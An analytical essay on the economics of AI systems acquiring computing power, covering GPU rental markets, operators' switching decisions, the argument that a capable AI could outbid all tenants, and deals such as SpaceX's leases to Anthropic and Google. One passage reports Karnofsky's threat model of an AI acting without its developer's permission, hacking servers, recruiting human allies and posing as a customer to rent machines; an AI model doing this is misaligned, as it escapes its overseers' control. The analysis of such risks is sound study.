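# Economic limits on how fast AI systems could acquire computing power

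## How computing power is sold, and who would buy it for an AI

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. AI systems need a great deal of it, both to learn from data (training) and whenever somebody uses them. Most of the machines are in data centres, and many are for rent, so an AI that does valuable work could in principle pay for its own hardware. On one argument, it could outbid every other user of data centres and spend its earnings on more machines until it ran on most of the world's computing power. Whether that is possible, and how quickly, depends largely on who owns the machines, on what terms they rent them out, what an hour of use costs and how much an AI can earn in that hour.

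### Chips, GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor suited to the calculations that make up an AI model. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the best-known GPU is Nvidia's H100. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) explains that GPUs were first designed for images and suit AI because they do many small calculations at the same time. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium.

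Rental companies sell computing power by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A machine with eight GPUs therefore supplies 192 GPU-hours a day. Because chips differ in speed, the size of a mixed fleet is usually given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of low-precision (8-bit) operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A current Google TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as roughly two-thirds of an H100. The measure covers only peak arithmetic speed. Memory and the speed of the links between chips also affect how much useful work a fleet does, so two fleets with the same total are not necessarily equally good.

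Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference, and it uses hardware for as long as it continues. AI differs from most software in how much hardware each running copy needs. Copying the file that holds a model costs almost nothing, but a working copy (an AI instance) occupies memory and processing time on particular chips, and nobody else can use that share of the chips meanwhile. If an instance needs eight GPUs, a thousand instances need about 8,000. The proportion is only approximate, since one set of chips can serve many requests at once and a partly idle machine can take on more work without extra hardware. Once the machines are full, though, running twice as many copies takes about twice the hardware.

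Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI split its use over the year roughly evenly between inference and R&D. The central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

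### Who controls the machines

An operator controls installed machines and decides whose work runs on them. A tenant pays an operator to use machines or data-centre space. The largest operators are the hyperscalers, technology companies that run their own services and most of which also rent machines to others. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

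Hyperscalers own most of the hardware but rent out only part of it. They also use their chips to develop their own models and to run products such as search and ad selection. Epoch AI finds it quite unclear which of these uses is the largest. Even a company's own AI lab has to compete for chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) points out that much of Google's hardware is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere.

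Neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than a hundred worldwide, including ten to fifteen that operate at a meaningful scale in the United States, though the count is rough. The biggest is CoreWeave, which ended 2025 with 43 data centres and more than 850 megawatts of power in use, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave lists hyperscalers as both competitors and customers. Microsoft, for example, rents machines from neoclouds and rents them on to its own customers, so a chip that looks available at a neocloud may already be in use by a hyperscaler's customers.

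Many operators lease their buildings. CoreWeave keeps its existing machines in leased buildings and, depending on the lease, may not control the generators, so after a power cut it might have to wait for the landlord and the utility to restore supply. A buyer who already has chips still needs a building with power and cooling, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips.

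AI developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The exception among specialist developers was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned most of its machines before SpaceX acquired the company. SpaceX has since started renting out computing power, and Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that it now makes more than half its money that way. A developer can therefore run its own hardware and also rent hardware to a direct rival.

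### The forms of sale

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells computing power in the standard ways, which its *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* describes. On-demand customers pay by the second for machines they can start and stop at any time. Spot customers pay less for machines that would otherwise be unused, but AWS can take them back. Reserved customers pay less for committing to a particular type of machine in a particular region for one or three years.

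These options suit AI work badly, because a large job needs many chips close together at the same time. AWS therefore also sells Capacity Blocks, which are GPU machines booked for a future date and placed near one another (AWS, *Capacity Blocks for ML*). Since November 2024 a customer has been able to book between one and 64 machines, or at most 512 GPUs, for up to six months, and to start almost at once if there is room (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024). The customer pays in full when booking. Machines start shutting down half an hour before the booking ends, whatever is running on them, as Yun explained on AWS's news blog when the service began. A full block is a lot of hardware for a start-up, but if its GPUs were H100s, OpenAI would have needed about 3,400 such blocks to match the computing power it was using at the end of 2025.

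Buyers of that size sign multi-year contracts instead. Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from such contracts, on "take-or-pay" terms, which means the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave also has a pay-as-you-go service, but it borrows against the multi-year contracts to buy its machines. An operator that finances its machines this way has good reason to prefer a customer who signs for years over one who offers a higher price for next week.

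In the largest deals, the customer gets an entire cluster, a set of machines wired together to work as one. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of capacity, and use it mainly to serve its paying customers (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*). The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Such a lease can multiply a tenant's hardware within weeks, but only if an operator has a finished cluster it is willing to lease.

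### Listed prices and negotiated prices

The price per GPU-hour on an operator's website is what small customers pay for small amounts. Large customers negotiate privately. BCG, a consultancy, notes that listed prices rarely match the real ones, because discounts, reservations and company-wide agreements go unreported. Operators offer discounts for large commitments because these protect them from having idle machines, and in return for the lower price the tenant gives up the right to leave. A GPU-hour also may or may not include fast networking, storage and technical support, and an hour in Virginia is no use to a customer whose data must stay in Frankfurt. Indices that try to track rents can give noticeably different prices for the same chip on the same day.

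The Colossus 1 deal shows that a negotiated price can be far from the going rate. Spread over 220,000 GPUs and the 730 hours of an average month, the monthly payment of $1.25 billion comes to nearly $8 per GPU-hour. BCG puts the going hourly rate for an H100 in April 2026 at $2.64. Part of the gap may reflect newer chips, since the cluster mixes several types, and part may reflect how urgently Anthropic needed capacity. The payment may also cover more than the machines in the press reports. The $8 figure is therefore a rough estimate of what one tenant pays, not a market price.

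Prices for chips bought outright are no more transparent. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips costs between $3.2 million and $3.5 million, depending on whether the buyer is a hyperscaler or a neocloud. For AMD's MI300X, it uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip and puts Microsoft's price near the bottom.

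### Three kinds of buyer

When people speak of an AI acquiring computing power, they usually picture the buyer as a company that runs the AI, as Anthropic runs its Claude models. The company's managers decide how much to rent, and the AI need not want anything or even know about the decision. Such a company can raise money from investors, sign a take-or-pay contract and wait for a building to be finished. It collects its AI's earnings in one account and can use them to pay for more machines.

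The computing power running an AI model can also grow without a central buyer. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it on rented machines. If a very capable model were available this way, thousands of customers might each rent a few GPUs for their own purposes. Together they could use a great deal of hardware, but nobody would control the total. The earnings would also be spread among the customers, who would each decide separately whether to spend them on more GPU-hours.

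An AI agent, a program built on a model that carries out long tasks by itself, could also rent machines and start further copies of itself if it had an account and a means of payment. The operator might see only another small customer. The obvious things for an agent to buy are on-demand and spot machines, and short bookings paid in advance. Long contracts are harder to get because a lender will want to know who pays if the customer stops. CoreWeave tells its investors that its customers' credit helps it borrow cheaply. An agent would probably need a company or a person to sign on its behalf, which would make this similar to the ordinary case of a company buying for an AI.

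Any buyer needs machines that are already installed and powered, and that are either free or occupied by a tenant who can be moved. Ordering new chips does not provide capacity quickly, because weeks or months can pass between their delivery and their first use, according to Epoch AI. The buyer also needs cash or credit before the AI's earnings come in. US export controls restrict who may use advanced chips, and CoreWeave warns that changes to them could stop it from serving some customers. All these buyers draw on the same stock of machines, so a company, a crowd of small customers and an agent that want capacity in the same week push up the price for one another.

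### More machines, or more work from each machine

An AI can get more done without acquiring more hardware. Engineers can rewrite the software so that each answer takes fewer calculations, or replace a large model with a smaller one that does the job nearly as well. They can also keep the chips busier. According to a figure from the software firm Cast AI, cited by BCG, some companies' GPU clusters do useful work only 5% of the time. Raising that to 50% would give ten times the output from the same chips. The leading AI developers probably have much less idle capacity, as BCG observes, so for them a tenfold gain would have to come from better software or models.

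Improvements of this sort need no seller, building or electricity contract, and they can spread to every machine an operator runs within days. They don't change the number of machines or the AI's share of the world's hardware, but they do change how much the AI earns from each GPU-hour, and so how much its owner can afford to pay for the next one.

### Rent and earnings

A tenant pays rent, P, for each GPU-hour. The AI's work brings in V per GPU-hour after all costs except rent, so the tenant's profit per GPU-hour is V − P.

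Suppose an AI instance checks insurance claims and runs on four GPUs. Insurers pay $30 for an hour of its work. Human review, payment fees and other expenses cost $6, which leaves $24 for four GPU-hours, so V is $6. If P is $3, the owner pays $12 in rent and keeps $12. The owner would still profit if P were $5, but would lose money if it were above $6.

V can change even when the AI stays the same. If claims arrive during only half the hours, rent is still due for the other half. Income and the other expenses halve, V falls to $3, and the profit disappears. If engineers instead fit the busy instance onto two GPUs, V doubles to $12, and its owner can outbid tenants it couldn't outbid before.

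## The argument that a capable AI would outbid every other tenant

Suppose company A has an AI that can do any job a skilled person can do remotely, from bookkeeping to founding a business, and no other company has a comparable one. Company C rents out GPUs and does no AI research. C's other tenants simulate drugs, recommend films or run weaker AI models, and none of them can afford more than $4 per GPU-hour. If A's AI brings in $20 per GPU-hour after all costs except rent, A can offer $5, rent all of C's GPUs and still make $15 per GPU-hour. A can then do the same at other cloud companies.

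A doesn't need much money to start with, because each dollar of rent brings back V/P dollars. If A spends everything it receives on more GPU-hours, the argument goes, its fleet grows by a factor of V/P each time its customers pay, until there is nothing left to rent. For the insurance-claims AI, V is $6 and P is $3. If customers pay once a month and neither figure changes, the fleet doubles every month and grows from 10,000 GPUs to about 10 million in ten months. If those were H100s, A would have more computing power than the five leading developers combined had at the end of 2025.

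The other tenants would still be outbid if a second company, B, had an equally capable AI. A and B would bid against each other at prices nobody else could pay, and C's machines would run a highly capable AI whichever of them won. But if B's AI brings in $18 per GPU-hour, A has to pay about $18 to keep the machines, and most of A's earnings go to C. Capable AI could therefore end up on most of the world's hardware without leaving either developer much money to grow with.

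### Objections and answers

An AI that could do any remote job earns nothing until somebody hires it. Firms have to hear about it, test it, trust it with their data and agree to pay, so its revenue can't grow faster than firms adopt it. An AI that starts its own businesses still has to find customers for them.

C also can't sell A machine hours that it has already promised to other tenants, so A might get only a small part of the world's capacity in the first round of buying. That could still matter a great deal to A, because going from 1% of the world's computing power to 3% would triple the number of copies it could run.

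Competitors may have bought up chips and data-centre space before A has anything to sell. The reply about company B applies if those competitors have similar AIs. But a government that controlled such an AI might refuse to run it on rented servers for fear of theft. Supporters of the outbidding argument accept this but expect the secrecy to last only months, until somebody steals the software or develops an equivalent. They think the delay matters only if the government, or a company that kept its AI off rented servers for the same reason, does something in those months that changes what happens afterwards.

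They take a similar view of other interruptions. A ban on developing more advanced models, or a war that cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, wouldn't by itself stop anyone from running an existing model on chips already installed. If one developer chose to hold back, less cautious ones might catch up within months.

A more awkward objection is that the argument is circular. To rent most of the world's machines at prices nobody else can match, A must already be earning enormous sums, which probably means that its AI already does a large share of the world's paid work. By then the economy has already been transformed, so the extra hardware can't have started the transformation. The argument still holds if A grows in steps, using the income from a small fleet to rent a larger one, but then it gives no reason to expect the AI to be running on most of the world's machines soon after launch.

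The remaining dispute is mostly about how quickly A could gain computing power. Critics agree with supporters that A's access would grow, but they don't think it obvious how fast, and supporters concede that A might for a time lack the cash or signed contracts to expand.

### Hardware overhang

The outbidding argument grew out of an older idea called hardware overhang, which is that when the software for a powerful AI arrives, enough hardware may already exist to run many copies. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from a forecast by several prominent AI researchers. They expected processing power greater than the human brain's to become cheap within a few decades and the software to probably follow within two more decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

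Anders Sandberg described their argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), the day after they presented it. If hardware is the obstacle to AI, the first human-level AI will need roughly the largest computer its makers can afford. They'll have little left for more copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, one AI needs only a small part of the available hardware, so its makers can run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version. Growth should therefore be gradual if AI arrives early and sudden if it arrives late. Sandberg leaned towards software as the obstacle, because a billionfold increase in hardware capacity since 1970 hadn't produced anything close to a comparable improvement in AI.

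Salamon (2011) pointed out that software minds could move to any available hardware and think faster there. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) called the idea "computing overhang" and described a scenario in which AIs are copied across the world's hardware until they outnumber people. But that hardware has owners, and getting it would require persuading them, paying them or stealing from them.

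In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used hardware overhang to help explain how an AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it. His model, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives it, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort going into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Plentiful hardware lowers recalcitrance, since a project that has used little of it can buy a lot more cheaply.

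Readers discussing *Superintelligence 6* asked why a project wouldn't already have bought that hardware if it was cheap and useful. On this view, developers would use up most of the overhang on the way to human-level AI. One participant suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal money, which its weaker predecessors couldn't. The participant thought this would help a few people in a basement but not a government project that already had all the money it needed.

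The outbidding argument builds on that answer. It requires only that an AI's work be worth more than whatever the machines are doing now, so it applies even when no machines are idle or cheap. It therefore fits 2026 better than the original overhang argument, because computing power is now scarce, as PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated, says Google AI Studio lead* describes. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the usual definition of an overhang, which is hardware that people can divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. The outbidding argument adds one way to divert it, which is to pay higher rent.

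*Taboo compute overhang*, a forum post, later found that researchers had come to use the term in several ways, and advised people to avoid it or define it whenever they use it. Its best candidate for a standard definition was how far developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. A reply to the post added that forecasts should be based on the hardware labs already use and the most that any one lab could get access to, not on the global supply. The outbidding argument is in effect that a lab with a sufficiently profitable AI could use most of that supply.

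### Copies on the developer's hardware and on the world's

A developer that has just trained a model already controls the machines it trained on. If it switches them all to running the model, the number of copies it can run at once is

N = T / (t × r)

where T is the number of calculations used in training, t is the length of the training run in seconds and r is the number of calculations per second that one copy needs.

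Holden Karnofsky used figures of this kind in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training takes 10^30 calculations and that a copy doing human-level work needs 10^14 per second. The calculations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. If training lasted a year, the same machines could run about 317 million copies at once. If it lasted 100 days, the machines must have been 3.65 times as fast, and they could run nearly 1.2 billion copies.

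In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei uses the same reasoning when he expects the resources used to train a powerful AI to be enough to run millions of instances of it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, that the end of training frees a large amount of hardware. The copies could run on this hardware without any operator accepting a bid. The estimate of millions assumes that the developer stops training and that the machines run the model as efficiently as they trained it. But each copy needs memory for its own work in progress, which can lower the number considerably.

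The developer may have machines beyond those used for the training run. If the run used a quarter of its fleet, the whole fleet could run four times as many copies as the training machines alone. But some of the other machines are already serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and other work in 2025, so moving everything to inference would only have about doubled the amount available for running models.

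If the training machines make up 2% of the world's computing power, using all of the world's hardware would raise Karnofsky's 317 million copies to about 16 billion. The developer could run the 317 million copies as soon as training ended. For the rest it would need other people's machines, and the calculation doesn't show how it would get them. An estimate for the first weeks after training should start from the developer's own hardware, because using the world's total assumes that the AI has already outbid everyone else.

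Karnofsky thinks the AIs could earn money and "buy or rent more hardware", which could quickly bring their number into the billions. Going from 317 million copies to three billion would take nearly ten times as much hardware, or the same hardware used nearly ten times as efficiently, and he expects the AIs to work on efficiency too. He also considers an AI acting without its developer's permission. It might break into some servers, recruit human allies and make money, then rent more machines through those allies or by posing as an ordinary customer. Karnofsky notes that a single AI would face little competition for server space if people had kept human-level AI to a small part of the world's hardware, but much more if many companies were already running such AIs.

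### The argument as five premises

For a capable AI to take over most of the world's computing power by paying for it, and to do so quickly, five things have to be true:

1. Operators gain by accepting the bid of the AI's owner.
2. The AI's earnings per GPU-hour, V, far exceed the rent, P.
3. The gap between V and P survives higher rents and rival bidders.
4. Computing power can change hands quickly.
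5. Earnings turn quickly into new capacity.

Premises 1 to 3 mainly determine how much computing power the AI ends up with, and premises 4 and 5 how soon.

The AI's owner can outbid every other tenant and still be refused if operators don't gain by accepting. For example, a cloud company might prefer to keep its chips for its own products. The owner would then get only the machines operators had no better use for, plus any it bought and installed itself.

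If V is only slightly above P, the AI is an ordinary profitable business. Other tenants can match its bids, and little is left over to pay for more machines. If V is below P, the fleet grows only as long as investors cover the losses. V also has to stay high as the fleet grows. If there isn't enough well-paid work, an AI might earn $20 per GPU-hour on the first thousand GPUs and $2 on the millionth.

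Premise 3 can fail even when the AI starts out very profitable. In the example where V is $6, raising the rent from $3 to $5 cuts the monthly growth factor from 2 to 1.2. After ten months, the original 10,000 GPUs have become about 62,000 instead of 10 million. At a rent of $6, growth stops, possibly long before the AI runs on most of the world's machines. If rival AI companies bid up the rent, the machines may still end up running capable AI, but the operators collect most of the gain.

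Slow transfers would delay the AI but might not reduce its final share. The AI's owner could outbid a tenant today but receive the machines only when that tenant's contract ends in two years. Competitors would have those two years to build similar AIs, and governments would have time to step in.

If earnings turn into capacity slowly, each round of growth has to wait for customers to pay, lenders to agree, or factories and builders to deliver. The AI might still take over many existing machines, perhaps in one large jump, but after that its fleet could grow only as fast as the world added new ones. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* argues that an AI that isn't a hardware expert would be better off doing what it does best and trading for improved hardware. It would then depend on the same suppliers as every other buyer.

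## When an operator gains by running AI instead of another tenant's work

An operator gains from the AI owner's bid only if it brings in more than the machines would earn from their best alternative use. Economists call those forgone earnings the opportunity cost. The opportunity cost doesn't include what the operator paid for the chips, because that money is already spent, whoever uses them.

### Idle machines and busy machines

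The reservation price is the lowest rent at which an operator gains by accepting a new tenant. For an idle machine, it is little more than the cost of running the machine, which is mostly electricity. Colossus 1 has roughly 1.4 kilowatts of power capacity per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At an illustrative electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one GPU costs about 11 cents an hour.

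Suppose the GPU cost $30,000 and its owner writes that off over five years, or about 68 cents an hour. A rent of 50 cents an hour would appear in the accounts as a loss, but the operator would still be 39 cents an hour better off than if the GPU sat idle. *Megawatts for Rent*, an article in the newsletter ARPU, calls idle capacity "pure loss" because chips lose value even when nobody uses them. An operator might still turn down 50 cents if it expects a better offer next week, or if its other tenants would demand the same discount.

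For a busy machine, the reservation price is what the current tenant pays plus the cost of switching. Engineers may have to move the old tenant's data, rearrange the network and test the machines, which earn nothing during that work. If the operator uses the machine for its own products, it has no rent to compare with the bid, so managers have to estimate how much those products would lose.

### The switching condition

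The operator gains by replacing its present tenant with the AI's owner if

u₁P₁ − c₁ − d₁ > u₀P₀ − c₀ − d₀ + S/H

where 1 stands for the AI's owner and 0 for the present tenant. P is the rent per GPU-hour, u the share of hours that the tenant pays for, c the running cost per hour and d the expected loss per hour from a tenant who stops paying. S is the one-off cost of switching, per chip, and H is the number of hours in the new lease.

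Suppose the present tenant pays $3.00 for 90% of the hours, which averages $2.70 an hour. The AI's owner offers $4.50 and would pay for 95% of the hours, an average of $4.28. Running costs are the same for both, neither is likely to default, and switching costs $3,000 per chip. Before the switching cost, the AI's bid is better by about $1.58 an hour. With these illustrative figures, the result depends on the length of the lease:

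| Length of new lease | Switching cost per hour | Operator's gain per hour | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $4.11 | −$2.53 | $7.17 |
| 90 days | $1.39 | $0.19 | $4.30 |
| One year | $0.34 | $1.23 | $3.20 |
| Three years | $0.11 | $1.46 | $2.96 |

The AI's bid wins only on leases longer than about 79 days, so it would win a one-year lease but not a one-month lease. On a three-year lease, the operator could accept slightly less than the $3.00 it gets now, because the AI's owner pays for more of the hours.

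A switching cost of $3,000 equals about 46 days of the current tenant's payments. That might be reasonable for a large cluster that needs rewiring, but a standard cloud machine can pass from one customer to the next for much less. If the switching cost were below about $1,150 per chip, the AI's bid would win even on a one-month lease.

A moderate risk of default does not change the operator's decision. If the AI's owner is a new company with a 20% chance of failing during the year and leaving three months' rent unpaid, the expected loss is 21 cents an hour, which lowers the operator's gain on a one-year lease from $1.23 to $1.02. The operator would do better with the other tenant only if the expected loss exceeded 29% of the rent, and there is no such risk if the AI's owner pays in advance.

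### Renting out machines or running a model

An operator can earn money from AI by renting its machines to the AI's owner, which brings in P, or by running a model itself and selling the output, which brings in V. If the insurance-claims AI earns $6 per GPU-hour and its owner offers $4.50 in rent, an operator with an equally good AI would earn more by refusing the offer and running its own, provided it has enough customers. An operator whose own model brings in only $2 per GPU-hour would earn more by accepting the rent.

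The number of customers matters because whoever runs the model bears the cost of hours when few people use it, whereas an operator that leases out its hardware under a take-or-pay contract is paid whether or not the tenant uses it. Even an operator with an excellent model may therefore prefer to lease to a tenant when demand for the model is uncertain.

There are also arrangements in between. AWS's Bedrock service, for example, runs other developers' models on AWS's machines and charges customers for using them. The operator and the developer have to agree on how to divide the income.

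AI occupies the machine in all these arrangements, but they affect the outbidding argument differently. If operators run their own models, or models whose weights anyone can download, the developer of the most capable AI gets neither machines nor income from those operators. To grow, the developer needs operators who prefer the rent it pays to what they could earn by running something themselves.

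Training complicates the comparison because a model earns nothing while it is being trained. An operator that expects its next model to be very profitable may turn down a rent well above what its current model earns.

### SpaceX rents its machines to rivals

SpaceX has faced this choice with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Its AI business, formerly xAI, built the Colossus data centres for its own Grok models but used less than half of their available capacity last year, according to internal documents described in TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete*. An opinion column, Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026), claims that the Grok chatbot was using only 11% of Colossus 1. If 11 of every 100 GPUs were working and each earned $20 an hour, the site would have averaged only $2.20 an hour across all its GPUs.

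A low reservation price didn't lead to an immediate deal. Several executives suggested renting out the idle machines, but Elon Musk refused until Anthropic approached the company in April 2026, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认 AI 研发落后对手*, a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. An operator can therefore forgo rental income for months because its chief executive has other plans for the machines.

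Colossus 1 was also worth less to SpaceX than to Anthropic. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cites people familiar with the matter who say SpaceX wanted to train models on Colossus 1 and two other sites together. The other sites were more than ten miles away, and data took too long to travel between the sites. The mixture of chips at Colossus 1 was also a problem, because fast chips have to wait for slow ones during training. Serving customers causes fewer such problems, since different groups of chips can answer different requests.

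Under the terms in SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after lower payments while the machines came into use, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The agreements cover machines at both Colossus 1 and Colossus II. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, puts the total at roughly 325,000 GPUs, which makes the rent about $5.27 per GPU-hour. The earlier estimate of nearly $8 is probably too high because it counted only the GPUs at Colossus 1.

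Google agreed to pay about twice as much per GPU. According to a regulatory filing reported by The Next Web, it will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs with the accompanying processors and memory, or about $11.46 per GPU-hour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who uses the slightly lower reported figure of $900 million, estimates that Google is paying roughly double the spot price for the same mix of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. He thinks AI developers accept such prices because they need many machines together and can't risk the theft of model weights or customers' data.

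If SpaceX fails to deliver all the machines on the agreed terms, Google can take fewer of them for a proportionately lower fee, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. A large contract's headline rent can therefore overstate what the operator will earn.

SpaceX's revenue has nevertheless grown very quickly. Its AI division brought in $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.25 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. In the third quarter its revenue was about $7.56 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that most of the AI revenue came from renting out data-centre capacity rather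 than from SpaceX's own models. These figures don't show whether building the data centres was a good investment, which is a separate question from how best to use them now.

Musk appears to have reached the same conclusion. IBTimes UK relays a report that he cares more about revenue per GPU than about Grok's benchmark scores, and that in August he renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Nicolas Owens, a Morningstar analyst cited by IT之家, thinks SpaceX can probably earn more for now by renting out machines than by running its own AI products, because Grok isn't a leading model.

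This is good evidence that an operator will rent to a direct competitor if the rent is high enough. It is weaker evidence about a cloud company whose machines are already busy, because many of SpaceX's GPUs had little other use. SpaceX also hasn't given up on its own models. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it published its prospectus, and that Musk wrote of the capacity Anthropic was using, "We might need it back at some point."

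### Meta considers becoming a landlord

Meta has more uses of its own for AI chips. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its advertising and apps could profitably use much more computing power than the company could give them. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta money grab is a plea to investors*, contrasts this with news eight months later that Meta planned to sell computing power to other companies.

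The Straits Times' *Meta planning cloud business to sell AI computing power* reports that Meta might either rent out its machines, as CoreWeave does, or run AI models, including its own Muse Spark models, and charge developers for access. Meta had not settled on either option in July 2026. It was reportedly also in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. At the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX, $10 billion would rent about 108,000 GPUs for two years.

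David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, thinks Meta's change of mind may be the first sign that technology companies have built too much computing capacity. If so, Meta would accept a low price from an AI's owner for its surplus machines, but the owner might have trouble getting the busy ones.

Zuckerberg denies that Meta has built too much. He says Meta is using all its computing power, but that outside offers are "so high" that renting some of it out may make sense, according to a Bloomberg interview quoted by ARPU. On his account, the bids have risen above the value of some of Meta's own work, as premise 1 requires. The rise in rents during 2026 fits his explanation better than a general surplus, though Meta could still have more of a particular kind of machine than it needs.

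Zuckerberg has an obvious interest in denying that he overspent. Meta's shares had fallen 14% in 2026 before the plan became public, and Hoffman thinks investors had lost patience with its spending on AI. Investors can easily see the income from a cloud business, but the benefits of better advertisements or future models are harder to measure. Managers under this pressure might rent out machines even when using them internally would be worth more in the long run.

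Meta's AI agent, also called Muse, shows how an operator's reservation price can change. KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 2026, and that about a quarter of them used it on a given day. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Muse needs so much computing power that Meta will take time to offer it in other countries. Meta could therefore use the machines to expand Muse instead of renting them out, but it would lose money for now.

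Zuckerberg expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Suppose it brings in $1 per GPU-hour today, before counting the cost of the hardware. If the same hardware could serve ten times as many people, each worth as much to Meta as before, it would bring in $10. Renting out a GPU for $5 an hour would then earn Meta more than running Muse this year, but less next year. A company in that position would want short leases, or at least the right to take its machines back, while the AI's owner would want to keep them.

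Meta also rents machines from CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. If it can rent a replacement for less than it receives for one of its own machines, it can accept the bid and still do all its own work, giving up at most the cost of the replacement. This works only while equivalent machines are available elsewhere, and it doesn't increase the total number of machines.

### Microsoft divides its chips

Microsoft has to divide its GPUs between Azure cloud customers and its own AI products, such as Copilot. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has admitted to rationing them, according to ARPU's *Meta Has Some Spare GPUs if You Want Them*, which gives no figures for the split. A company that is rationing GPUs can't accept a large new tenant without taking some from its existing customers or its own products.

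Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft gets $3 per GPU-hour from a cloud customer and $30 a month from a Copilot subscriber. A subscriber who uses six GPU-hours a month brings in $5 per GPU-hour, but one who uses 15 brings in $2, so Microsoft would rather serve the cloud customer than the heavy subscriber. If an AI's owner offered $4.50 per GPU-hour, Microsoft would gain by moving machines from cloud customers and heavy subscribers to the AI, but it would keep serving light subscribers.

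The way customers pay therefore affects the reservation price. Dayen reports that AI companies have switched business customers from subscriptions to paying by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Under this pricing, a heavy user brings in more money, so is no longer the obvious customer to drop when a higher bid arrives.

Microsoft's own products can also be worth more than their direct revenue, because a company that buys Copilot in a package with Word and Excel may be less likely to move to a competitor. Similarly, turning away cloud customers can lose Microsoft more than the GPU rental, since they may take their other business with them. An outsider who knows only the price of a GPU-hour can't easily tell which use Microsoft should give up first.

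### Bitcoin miners replace their machines

Bitcoin miners earn money by repeating one simple calculation a huge number of times. They generally use chips that can do nothing else, so outbidding a miner doesn't give an AI any usable computing power. But the miner does have a site with a large supply of electricity, which has become hard to find.

Some former miners now rent out GPUs. In Telecom Ramblings' *Why colos are moving up the stack into bare metal and GPUaaS* (2026), Bernie Margulies gives the example of IREN, which needs to buy $5.8 billion of hardware to fill 200 megawatts. At Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, that would power about 147,000 GPUs, at nearly $40,000 each. Newer chips can draw more power, so there might be considerably fewer GPUs, each costing more.

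Margulies says a typical GPU project earns back its cost in 24 to 30 months. To do that, each GPU in this example would need to earn between $1.80 and $2.25 an hour after running costs. The site gives up much less than that in mining income. If mining brings in $100 per megawatt-hour of electricity (again an illustrative figure), the power used by one GPU would earn about 14 cents an hour from mining.

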